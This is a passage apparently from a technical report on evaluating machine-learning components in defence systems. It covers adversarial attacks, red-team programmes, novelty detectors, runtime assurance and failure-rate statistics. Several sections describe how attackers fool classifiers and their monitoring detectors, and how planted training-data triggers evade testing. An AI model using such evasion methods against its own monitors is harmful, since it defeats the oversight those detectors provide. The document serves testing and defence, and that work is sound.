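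*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attackers and defenders that repeatedly adapted to each other on a walking robot. With a defence on, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that could stop it when undefended, and in only 14 of 30 runs against attacks that had not stopped it. The defences did no harm when there was no attack, so some of them may have reacted badly to weak attacks. Testers should therefore include attacks that seem too weak to stop an undefended system.

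### From Go to physical defence

The win rates against KataGo do not predict how often an attacker would beat a defensive system. Go has exact rules, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can lose games without consequence. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor to practise against an exact copy of KataGo. Someone planning to fly drones into an airport usually has no copy of its defensive system, gets few attempts, and may lose a drone or be arrested each time.

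However, an attacker may not need to practise against the exact system. The ring attack won 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other Go programs without any practice against them. A human expert who had studied recorded games of the attack won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by somebody else. A counter-drone product on open sale, or one lost in battle, could give an opponent the practice that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

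The lesson about test design carries over best. A repair that stops the known attack has passed a regression test, but the evaluator still has to look for new attacks on the repaired version.

An attacker in the physical world faces constraints that an attacker in Go does not. A pattern painted on a drone has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light, without preventing the drone from flying. It may also have to fool more than one kind of sensor.

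The system also captures many images of each drone. Suppose a pattern fools a classifier on 60 per cent of single images, and the system identifies a drone once it classifies three of ten images correctly. If the errors were independent, the system would identify the drone 83 per cent of the time. If the pattern instead fooled the classifier on either every image of a flight or none, the figure would be 40 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, and only a test of the whole tracking process can measure it.

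Physical attacks can still succeed despite these limits. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested clothes with a pattern meant to hide the wearer from software that detects people. The pattern was designed against three defended detectors and defeated nine. Its success rate against most of them fell with distance but stayed above 20 per cent at every distance tested. One defence had performed well in simulation only because the simulated clothes were less realistic. Random tests can also mislead. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that an existing defence for aerial images coped well with random patches on objects but not with patches that an attacker had designed and could physically produce.

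### Red teams, GARD and SABER

Unlike attack software, a human red team can consider whether an attacker could get at the training data. The National Academies study recommends that red teams work closely with ordinary testers. It also warns that ordinary cyberattacks may be a bigger risk than attacks on the learned component, which matters when a test can cover only one of them.

Some attacks are impractical to test for. If an opponent has tampered with the training data, the component may behave normally until a secret trigger appears, and testers can't try every possible trigger. The study suggests that testers plant their own trigger and check whether the system's monitoring detects the failure.

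At a 2022 workshop reported in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described separate tests for natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. The tests for attacks also measure how well a system diagnoses an attack and recovers from it. Testers should report the two results separately, since an average could hide the result for attacks.

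DARPA has run two programmes on the subject. It set up the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). Its public results are mostly tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a testbed called Armory, a library of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches, and practice defences that Google researchers call "test dummies". Evaluators can use Armory to change a scenario and repeat the test across many attacks (DARPA, 2021). The practice defences may be the most useful for a new evaluation team, which can check whether it can break a defence known to be weak before anyone relies on its verdict about a real one.

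In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), a DARPA official says GARD built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Neither he nor the programme page gives scores, so outsiders cannot compare those defences with the ones that later failed.

The newer programme, SABER, is building a red team to attack AI in military vehicles under field conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about the system it attacks, which should show how much an attacker gains from each level of access. The team must also consider several sensors at once: colour cameras and laser ranging on a ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on a drone.

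AFCEA, a defence and electronics association, describes four months of planning followed by nine months that include four exercises. The exercises use uncrewed ground vehicles and are meant to set baseline measures for attackers and defenders. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

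### Whether worst-case tests are too pessimistic

An engineer could reasonably object that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Few real opponents know every parameter of a classifier, and hardly any can control what its camera records. In explaining SABER, DARPA concedes that researchers have usually tested these attacks under "relatively pristine control" and that nobody has demonstrated them in operations. Preparing for these attacks can also make a classifier less accurate in normal use. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the training that protected best against small pixel changes lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points.

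The objection applies to tests that give the attacker unlimited powers, since every component fails them and the results can't help anyone choose between products. It is much weaker against tests of the worst case within a realistic threat model. An evaluator can run the test at several levels of attacker access and budget and report the failure rate at each. A component that withstands a white-box attack is probably safe from weaker attackers too, provided the attack was competent. A component that fails only under white-box access may still be worth buying if its owner can keep the design secret and has a plan for a leak.

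A buyer can also weigh the two risks against each other. If π is the chance that an attack comes from somebody who knows the component's weakness, the expected failure rate is

(1 − π) × *R*<sub>avg</sub> + π × *R*<sub>worst</sub>

Suppose classifier A fails on 3 per cent of ordinary threats and 70 per cent of worst-case ones, while classifier B fails on 8 and 30 per cent. A fails less often overall only if π, the proportion of threats that are worst-case, is below about 11 per cent. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, π is close to zero because most other pilots also want to avoid a collision, so A is the sensible choice. For an air defence, π is hard to estimate and likely to rise after the first successful attack.

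## Testing whether the system recognises a new threat

If developers cannot show that a component will handle new threats correctly, they can try to show that the system will detect a new threat and stop relying on the component. The system could then hand the decision to an operator, slow down to gain time, or use a simpler rule. For example, a delivery drone can hover when its camera shows something unfamiliar, and an air defence system can rely on an unfamiliar contact's speed, height and heading instead of the learned classifier.

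This fallback strategy depends on a novelty detector, a function that scores how unfamiliar an input is. When the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the input and the system does not use the classifier's answer. Testers have to check that the detector flags new threats without flagging too many familiar contacts, and that the fallback does better on the flagged contacts than the classifier would have.

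### Four novelty scores

Most novelty detectors reuse numbers that the classifier produces anyway. A typical neural network turns an image *x* into a list of features, *h*(*x*), and then turns the features into one number for each label *c*, called a logit, *z*<sub>c</sub>. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest novelty score is the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

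max<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>, where *p*<sub>c</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>)

A low value means that the classifier does not strongly favour any label, which the detector treats as a sign of novelty. However, softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energy score also takes account of their overall size:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ exp(*z*<sub>k</sub> / *T*)

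*T* is a constant, often 1. A higher energy means a less familiar input. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives logits of 10, 4 and 2 for a familiar quadcopter, and 5, −1 and −3 for a strange object. The maximum softmax probability is 0.997 for both, but the energy is about −10 for the quadcopter and −5 for the strange object.

Other scores use the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the closest label:

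*D*(*x*) = min<sub>c</sub> (*h*(*x*) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h*(*x*) − μ<sub>c</sub>)

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average for label *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a label. Dividing by this variation makes a difference count for more in a feature that usually varies little. A gap of 2 contributes 16 to *D* if the feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 2.

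The Mahalanobis distance works best when the examples of each label form a single compact cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a score that does not need this assumption. It scales each list of features to length 1 and measures the distance to the *k*th closest training example:

*r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = ‖*u* − *u*<sub>(k)</sub>‖, where *u* = *h*(*x*) / ‖*h*(*x*)‖

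The system has to store the features of its training examples to do this, which may be hard in the nose of an interceptor. For ImageNet, that means 1.28 million lists of features.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

AUROC, used earlier for ranking attacks above harmless traffic, here measures how reliably a detector ranks new inputs above known ones. Guessing gives 0.5. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared its own score with 15 existing ones on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, using images from five other collections as the new inputs. The table gives the AUROC of three of these scores.

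| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Energy was the best of the three scores on RegNet and the worst on ViT-B/16, so a good result with one network is weak evidence that a score will work well with another. TriScore, which combines energy with two other signals, averaged 0.83 across the four networks, and seven of the 15 existing scores did better. However, on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, TriScore had the highest average AUROC on every network, though only between 0.62 and 0.72.

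Researchers also report FPR95, a name they use for two different quantities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of new inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of known ones. In tests on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, this share averaged over 60 per cent for softmax, energy and similar scores.

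Gursoy and Mansard measure the share of known inputs that a detector flags as new when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of new ones. In their tests on small images, with some kinds of object held out, nearest-neighbour scoring flagged an average of 49 per cent of known inputs. The figure was 15 per cent for handwritten digits and 69 per cent for photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection.

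Suppose an air defence system tracks 1,000 contacts of known types and 10 of a new type. The table shows what each result would mean for its operators.

| Result | Known contacts flagged | New contacts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of new inputs accepted, with 95% of known inputs accepted | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| 49% of known inputs flagged, with 95% of new inputs flagged | 490 | 9 or 10 | 2% |

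A buyer needs to know which definition a supplier used. Someone who applied the first definition to the 49 per cent figure would expect about 50 false flags and 5 missed threats, but the test result implies 490 false flags. The table does not show which detector is better, because the two results come from different images.

Most flags are wrong in both rows because new contacts are rare. If the system tracked 500 known and 500 new contacts, the detector in the first row would flag 25 of the known ones and 200 of the new ones, so 89 per cent of its flags would be right. Benchmarks often use an even mix like this. For example, in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) used equal numbers of known and unknown objects to test classifiers that adjust themselves during use.

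Even with that mix, rejecting unknown objects reduced accuracy on known ones. On heavily degraded photographs, one of the best methods labelled 84 per cent of known objects correctly when it rejected nothing. With the threshold that gave the best balance, it rejected 90 per cent of unknown objects but labelled 65 per cent of known ones correctly.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking mistakes

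A classifier can label an unfamiliar input correctly. Rainey and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour scoring on their four radar classifiers, which had learned from simulated images with heavy noise added. They set the threshold to flag about 1 per cent of images like those used in training. When they removed the noise, the detector flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the simulated images, although the classifiers labelled 91 to 99 per cent of them correctly. A system that declined to decide on the flagged images would have discarded mostly correct answers.

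The detector also accepted many images that the classifiers got wrong. The table gives the results for 1,345 measured images of the same ten vehicles. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Classifier | Images flagged | Correct among accepted images | Correct among flagged images | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 76% | 52% | 47% |
| B | 30% | 85% | 69% | 47% |
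| C | 16% | 83% | 72% | 23% |
| D | 32% | 92% | 78% | 56% |

Every classifier did worse on the flagged images, so the detector was better than flagging images at random. But it missed about half of the errors for three of the classifiers and three quarters for the fourth. It also flagged all 7,200 ordinary photographs and all 7,200 images of random noise, so a tester who had used only photographs and noise as "new" inputs would have reported a perfect detector.

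Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every new image and no familiar ones. They tested it by combining three sets of familiar images with 27 sets of new ones. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the image classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the new images were familiar ones that had been blurred, brightened or altered to fool the classifier.

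Novelty can also be hard to define. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent. If testers count the brightened images as new, a good novelty detector will reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by the classifier errors it catches. They define a classifier's scope as the inputs it labels correctly, and they want the monitor to flag everything else. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard: a good monitor rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is new. The choice of standard can change which product a buyer prefers. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of new inputs.

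### Why a new threat can look familiar

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fully solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its known labels. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the new objects. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a classifier that separates aircraft from birds by size may have no feature that distinguishes a bird-sized drone from a bird.

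Confidence scores can also be low for familiar but ambiguous images, such as a distant speck that could be a gull or a known type of drone, making them look like new threats. Confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 at distinguishing ImageNet photographs that could reasonably have several labels from photographs of new objects.

Modelling the known data more accurately does not necessarily help either. Suppose a feature of known contacts has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the same feature of a new drone has a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A detector with a perfect model of the known contacts treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that treats only high values as unfamiliar reaches 0.92, because it raises no false alarms on low values, which the drone hardly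 ever produces. But nobody could know to flag only high values without data on the drone. In general, the chance that an input is new depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | new) / *p*(*x* | known), and the training data contain information about only the denominator.

Larger networks learn more features, which helps, but Li and colleagues estimated that no score could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on a hard set of new objects, even with the largest network they tested. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images improved detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10 per cent. A counter-drone system trained this way might flag more new drones but recognise fewer familiar ones in fog.

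Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect new inputs reliably. For example, if a new drone can produce the same features as a gull, a detector that accepts the gull must also accept the drone. Fang also shows that the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and identifies settings where detection can be learned.

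Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given kind, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary between problems. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several problems that are impossible under the uniform requirement become possible under the non-uniform one. Their result is less useful to testers than to theorists, because a tester may have no way to work out how much data is enough for a threat that nobody has seen.

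Novelty detectors can still be good at catching inputs that are nothing like the training data, such as the output of a broken sensor. The theory and the experiments suggest that they are least dependable when a new threat resembles something harmless, which is how an opponent would want it to look.

### Testing the detector on threats it was not tuned on

Held-out threat families can test the detector as well as the classifier, but only if the team also keeps them out of the detector's tuning. A team with 15 families might train the classifier on ten, use two more to choose among novelty scores, and set aside the last three until the final test.

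The threshold should come from known inputs alone, because nobody will have examples of the real unseen threat. Rainey and colleagues sorted the nearest-neighbour distances of their known images and put the threshold at the 99th percentile. The version of FPR95 in *TriScore* instead sets the threshold using the new inputs, so it can be used to compare detectors but not to choose a threshold for operators. For a fixed threshold, Gursoy and Mansard use the 95th percentile of known inputs.

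Tuning a detector on one new threat can make it worse at detecting a different one. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best exposed one set of new images, the Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting two other sets. They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labelled "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

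Thresholds can carry over better than features do. Li and Shelhamer chose theirs using four kinds of image damage, such as blur, and the same thresholds were also the best for 15 other kinds. This is encouraging for known objects in new conditions, but it is weaker evidence that thresholds will carry over to new types of threat, because the experiment changed the kind of damage rather than the kind of unknown object.

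The test should include harmless but unfamiliar contacts, such as an unusual bird or an airship, because operators will also have to deal with the flags these trigger. It should also include familiar contacts that the classifier often gets wrong. Testers should report results for each family separately, as they would for the classifier.

An opponent who knows about the detector can design a threat to get past both the detector and the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard gave an attacker full knowledge of TriScore and set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of ordinary images. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Depending on the network, between 86 and 99 per cent of the altered images fooled the classifier without raising a flag. When the attacker targeted only the classifier, the figure was between 16 and 77 per cent. The altered images also got past energy,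 softmax and several other scores that the attacker had not targeted. A drone's operator cannot edit pixels, but the gap between the two attacks is good evidence that tests of a detector should include an attacker who targets it.

### Scoring the whole system

Catching an error is useful only if the fallback then does something better. Without a detector, the error rate is P(*f* wrong). With one, it is

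P(accepted and *f* wrong) + P(flagged and fallback wrong)

The detector therefore lowers the error rate by

P(flagged and *f* wrong) − P(flagged and fallback wrong)

This is positive only if the fallback makes fewer mistakes than the classifier on the flagged inputs. The fallback's error rate on other inputs does not matter.

In the radar experiment, suppose the fallback is an analyst who identifies the vehicle correctly in 65 per cent of flagged images. Classifier A was right about 212 of its 406 flagged images. The analyst would be right about 264, or 52 more. Classifier D was right about 336 of its 432 flagged images. The analyst would be right about 281, or 55 fewer. Using this analyst would therefore reduce errors with A but increase them with D, even though the detector caught a larger share of D's errors than of A's.

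Testers can weight these errors by severity, as with benchmark scores. They should also record how long the fallback takes and count an answer that arrives too late as an error.

To calculate any of this, testers need to run the classifier, detector and fallback on the same contacts. Multiplying the detector's published detection rate by the fallback's average accuracy is not enough, because the flagged contacts are often the hardest for the fallback too. For example, an analyst may also have trouble with an image too blurred for the classifier to identify reliably.

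### The runtime assurance architecture

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a design for this strategy called runtime assurance. The learned model runs alongside an alternate model that is less capable but more dependable. For each input, a decision module chooses which of the two outputs to use. The guidebook suggests questions for the module to consider:

- Is the system in a state that was rare or absent during training?
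- Is the input outside the range of the development data?
- Is the output outside the range that the model produced during development?
- Would a very small change in the input alter the output?

A novelty score is one way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but other signals can help. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an object's size and position make sense and whether its label keeps changing from one image to the next. A contact whose label alternates between "gull" and "drone" deserves attention even if each image looks familiar.

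European aviation guidance also covers a network's internal representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether these contain the features the network normally uses for its prediction, and discarding the prediction if they are missing. This is meant to catch cases where an image looks normal but the network gives a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

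For the port in the earlier example, the alternate model might be a set of written rules that ranks contacts by speed, height and heading. Engineers could inspect the rules, but they would still have to test them on the contacts that the learned model handles badly. A drone might be unfamiliar to the classifier and also fly too slowly for the rules to treat it as dangerous.

The Department of Defense wants testers to verify that the system switches between the two models in time, in both directions, and that the models do not interact in harmful ways. For example, if a contact's novelty score keeps crossing the threshold, the system could switch back and forth every second and never settle on a target. Developers could prevent this by requiring the score to stay low for a few seconds before the system returns to the learned model. Testers could then check whether that delay is short enough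 in a fast attack.

The guidebook warns that runtime assurance can complicate testing considerably. If the system misses a drone, the fault may lie in the learned model, the decision module, the alternate model or the switch between the two models. Testers can separate these causes in a simulator by forcing a switch at chosen moments, regardless of the novelty score, and measuring how long the alternate model takes to give a usable answer. They also have to check that the equipment has enough power and cooling to run all these components.

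### When only seconds remain

A person can replace the alternate model. In that case, the guidebook tells testers to look at the person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias. If the person responds too slowly, the fallback may not work at all.

Suppose a cruise missile flies towards the port at 250 metres per second. The system first tracks it 15 kilometres away, and an interceptor has to launch before the missile comes within 5 kilometres, which leaves 40 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to flag the missile as unfamiliar, and an operator takes 15 seconds to judge each contact. If the missile is the only contact flagged, the operator finishes with 20 seconds to spare. If two gulls are ahead of it in the queue, the operator decides 10 seconds too late. Sorting the queue by time remaining would put the missile first, but it would not help against three missiles arriving together.

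When time runs out, the system has to do something with the contact. If it holds fire, it has in effect treated the contact as harmless, and if it fires, it has treated it as hostile. If *p* is the chance that a flagged contact is a threat, and firing always stops it, firing by default does less expected harm only when

*p* × cost of letting a threat through > (1 − *p*) × cost of shooting a harmless contact

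In the example with 50 known and 4 new contacts flagged, suppose all the known ones are harmless and all the new ones are threats. Firing by default is then better only if letting a threat through is more than 12.5 times as bad as shooting a harmless contact. Near a busy airport, where some of those 50 contacts could be airliners, holding fire is the better default. A warship under missile attack, far from civil traffic, would have fewer harmless contacts to flag, and its commander could reasonably choose to fire by default. Someone with authority over the use of force should choose the default in advance for each place and situation, rather than leave it to whoever sets the novelty threshold.

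According to the Department of Defense's summary of its directive, an autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within a time that fits the commander's intent, obtain further orders, or terminate the engagement. If the commander has not approved automatic fire at unfamiliar contacts and there is no time to ask, the weapon must terminate the engagement. This prevents it from shooting down an airliner it does not recognise, but also lets unfamiliar missiles through.

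The system can often gain time by starting with actions that are easy to reverse. It can point a second sensor at the contact, prepare an interceptor and warn people to take cover before anyone decides whether to fire. An aircraft whose landing camera becomes unreliable can climb away and try again if it is still high enough. An intrusion-detection system can slow a suspicious connection while an analyst checks it, although the delay may harm the user if the connection carries hospital data or controls a machine.

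Testers should run timed trials with real operators and a realistic number of false flags. An operator expecting a single staged threat will probably respond faster than one who has already dismissed 50 flags caused by gulls that day. In some trials, nobody should respond, so that the team can see what the system does by default.

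## How strong a claim a limited number of tests supports

Even after choosing its trials well, a team must work out what the results show about threats it will meet later. If a counter-drone system stops the drone in all 60 of its live trials, a high failure rate is implausible, but the system could still fail.

### The zero-failure bound

If the system fails on a random threat with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system with a 10 per cent failure rate would pass 60 trials in a row about once in 550 attempts, so 60 straight successes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the failure rate were 2 per cent, the system would still pass all 60 trials 30 per cent of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence that the rate is zero rather than 2 per cent.

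By convention, testers rule out every *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper limit:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
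| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises both the limit and the number of trials needed. With one failure in 60 trials, the limit is 7.7 per cent. A team with one failure needs 473 trials in total to support a limit of 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the method, not the chance that this particular system is below the limit. Calculating that chance would require some view of the system formed before the trials.

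The calculation also requires the trials to meet certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list those in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. The tests must be independent and have the same mix of cases as real use, testers must be able to detect any failure, and more than 100 tests must run with no failures. Engineers came close to meeting these conditions at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where they put the reactor's protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. Failures were easier to detect because the right response was nearly always to shut the reactor down, and starting the software from the same state each time helped keep the tests independent.

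Independence is harder to get on a test range. If a team flies six trials a day for ten days, each day's six may share the weather, the drone and the crew. In the extreme case, where all six always succeed or fail together, the team has ten results instead of 60 and the limit is 26 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the odd result that a few failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty, probably because scattered failures are evidence that the tests do not all repeat one another.

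### Very low failure rates

The most demanding systems would need far more tests than anyone could run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

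Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of running a billion more. Requiring a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, since even that rate leaves about a one in ten chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

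In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

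Air defences have a looser target for stopping missiles, because a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would be excellent. But supporting that claim requires 299 successful live intercepts, which at four a year would take 75 years. The limit on shooting at airliners must be much stricter, although it is easier to test because the system can watch real traffic with its weapons disconnected. A claim of fewer than one wrong engagement per million flights requires about 3 million flights tracked without one. An airport with 1,000 flights a day would supply them in eight years, and ten such airports in ten months.

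### Adding the threats nobody tested

Like a benchmark score, each of these limits holds only if future threats come from the same mix as the tests. If a share *q* of real threats belongs to kinds that nobody tested, the overall failure probability is

*p*<sub>total</sub> = (1 − *q*) × *p*<sub>known</sub> + *q* × *p*<sub>unseen</sub>

The 60 clean trials limit *p*<sub>known</sub> to 4.9 per cent but do not limit *p*<sub>unseen</sub>, which could be 100 per cent. If a fifth of real threats are of untested kinds, the defensible upper limit across all threats is 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 100, or about 24 per cent.

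| Share of threats of untested kinds | Limit after 60 clean trials | Limit after 299 | Limit after any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.0% | above 0% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 5.9% | above 5% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 20.8% | above 20% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 50.5% | above 50% |

Going from 60 trials to 299 lowers the limit by nearly four percentage points if every kind of threat has been tested, but by only three if untested kinds make up a fifth of threats. In the second case, more trials against the tested kinds can never bring the limit below 20 per cent.

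Bishop and Povyakalo treat the more general case, in which every class of event has had some tests but the mix was wrong. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of class *i* in real use and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of clean tests of it, the 95 per cent limit on overall failure is approximately

3 × max(*w*<sub>i</sub> / *n*<sub>i</sub>)

The class with the fewest tests relative to its share of events sets the upper limit on the failure rate. In one example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 0.1 per cent, but only six of those tests cover one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2 per cent of events instead of 0.2 per cent, the limit rises to 4 per cent.

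The 24 per cent is the strongest claim that the trials alone support. It assumes that a system which stopped 60 quadcopters would miss every fixed-wing drone. That would be absurd as a forecast, but the trials do not rule it out. A team that wants to claim more needs some other reason to think that *q* or *p*<sub>unseen</sub> is small.

### Estimating how often new kinds appear

Records of past encounters contain some information about *q*. Suppose an airport has logged 200 drones and six of the kinds in the log appear only once. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, puts the chance that the next drone is of a new kind at

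*q* ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of encounters) = 6/200 = 3 per cent

We can see why this works by removing each drone from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. If it doesn't, the drone counts as new, which happens only when the log contains that kind once. Six of the 200 drones are new in this sense. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends this leave-one-out argument to encounters that don't fall into clear-cut kinds, counting an encounter as new if it is more than a chosen distance from all the others.

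With *q* at 3 per cent, 60 clean trials give a limit of 7.7 per cent, even if every new kind gets through. However, six is a small count. If it varies as counts of rare events usually do, the long-run average could plausibly be nearly 12, so 6 per cent is a more cautious figure for *q* and raises the limit to 10.6 per cent. If the statements about *q* and *p*<sub>known</sub> each hold with 95 per cent confidence, the combined claim is guaranteed only 90 per cent confidence.

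The error can be larger than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case squared error is about 0.61/*n*. For 200 encounters, that is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, although the error would be smaller for most sources of data. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every possible source. An estimate of zero, which the formula gives when every kind in the log appears at least twice, is particularly hard to believe.

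Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species, and the tools that feed it random inputs as collectors. If no error has appeared so far, an error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error.

An air defence team has to be careful about what it counts. The estimate rises if analysts treat each home-built drone as its own kind, and falls if they call everything with four rotors a quadcopter. Swarms also distort it, because a new kind that arrives 30 at a time appears 30 times in the log and never counts as seen once. Counting raids instead of drones avoids this, but leaves fewer encounters.

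Like the rank bound for held-out families, the estimate is plausible for hobbyists who accidentally fly drones too close to a runway but fails against an opponent. An opponent can keep a new drone out of the log until the day of the attack and then use only that drone. The method is probably more useful for estimating how often an airport's classifier will encounter an unfamiliar harmless object, since no one chooses which birds and light aircraft turn up.

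### Worst cases near the tested distribution

Another approach is to assume that future threats differ from the tested ones by a limited amount, and calculate the highest failure rate possible within that limit. Statisticians call this approach distributionally robust.

One measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the distance is at most *d*, the failure rate can rise by at most *d*. With 60 trials without a failure and *d* at 10 per cent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9 + 10, or about 15 per cent. Replacing a fifth of the threats with new kinds gives a distance of up to 20 per cent, which raises the limit to about 25 per cent, nearly the same as the limit from the known/unseen split.

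A team can instead assume that no situation will become more than, for example, three times as common as it was in the tests. The limit is then 3 × 4.9, or about 15 per cent. This assumption suits changes in season or traffic but excludes new threats, because any increase from zero is more than threefold. Whether a "robust" guarantee covers new threats therefore depends on how it measures the distance between test conditions and real use.

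*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a robot safety threshold that is calibrated on runs of one controller and valid only for that controller. Updating the controller changes the robot's movements, so the researchers add a margin for the difference between the old and new versions. They can calculate this margin because they made the change themselves, but nobody can calculate it for a change that an opponent makes.

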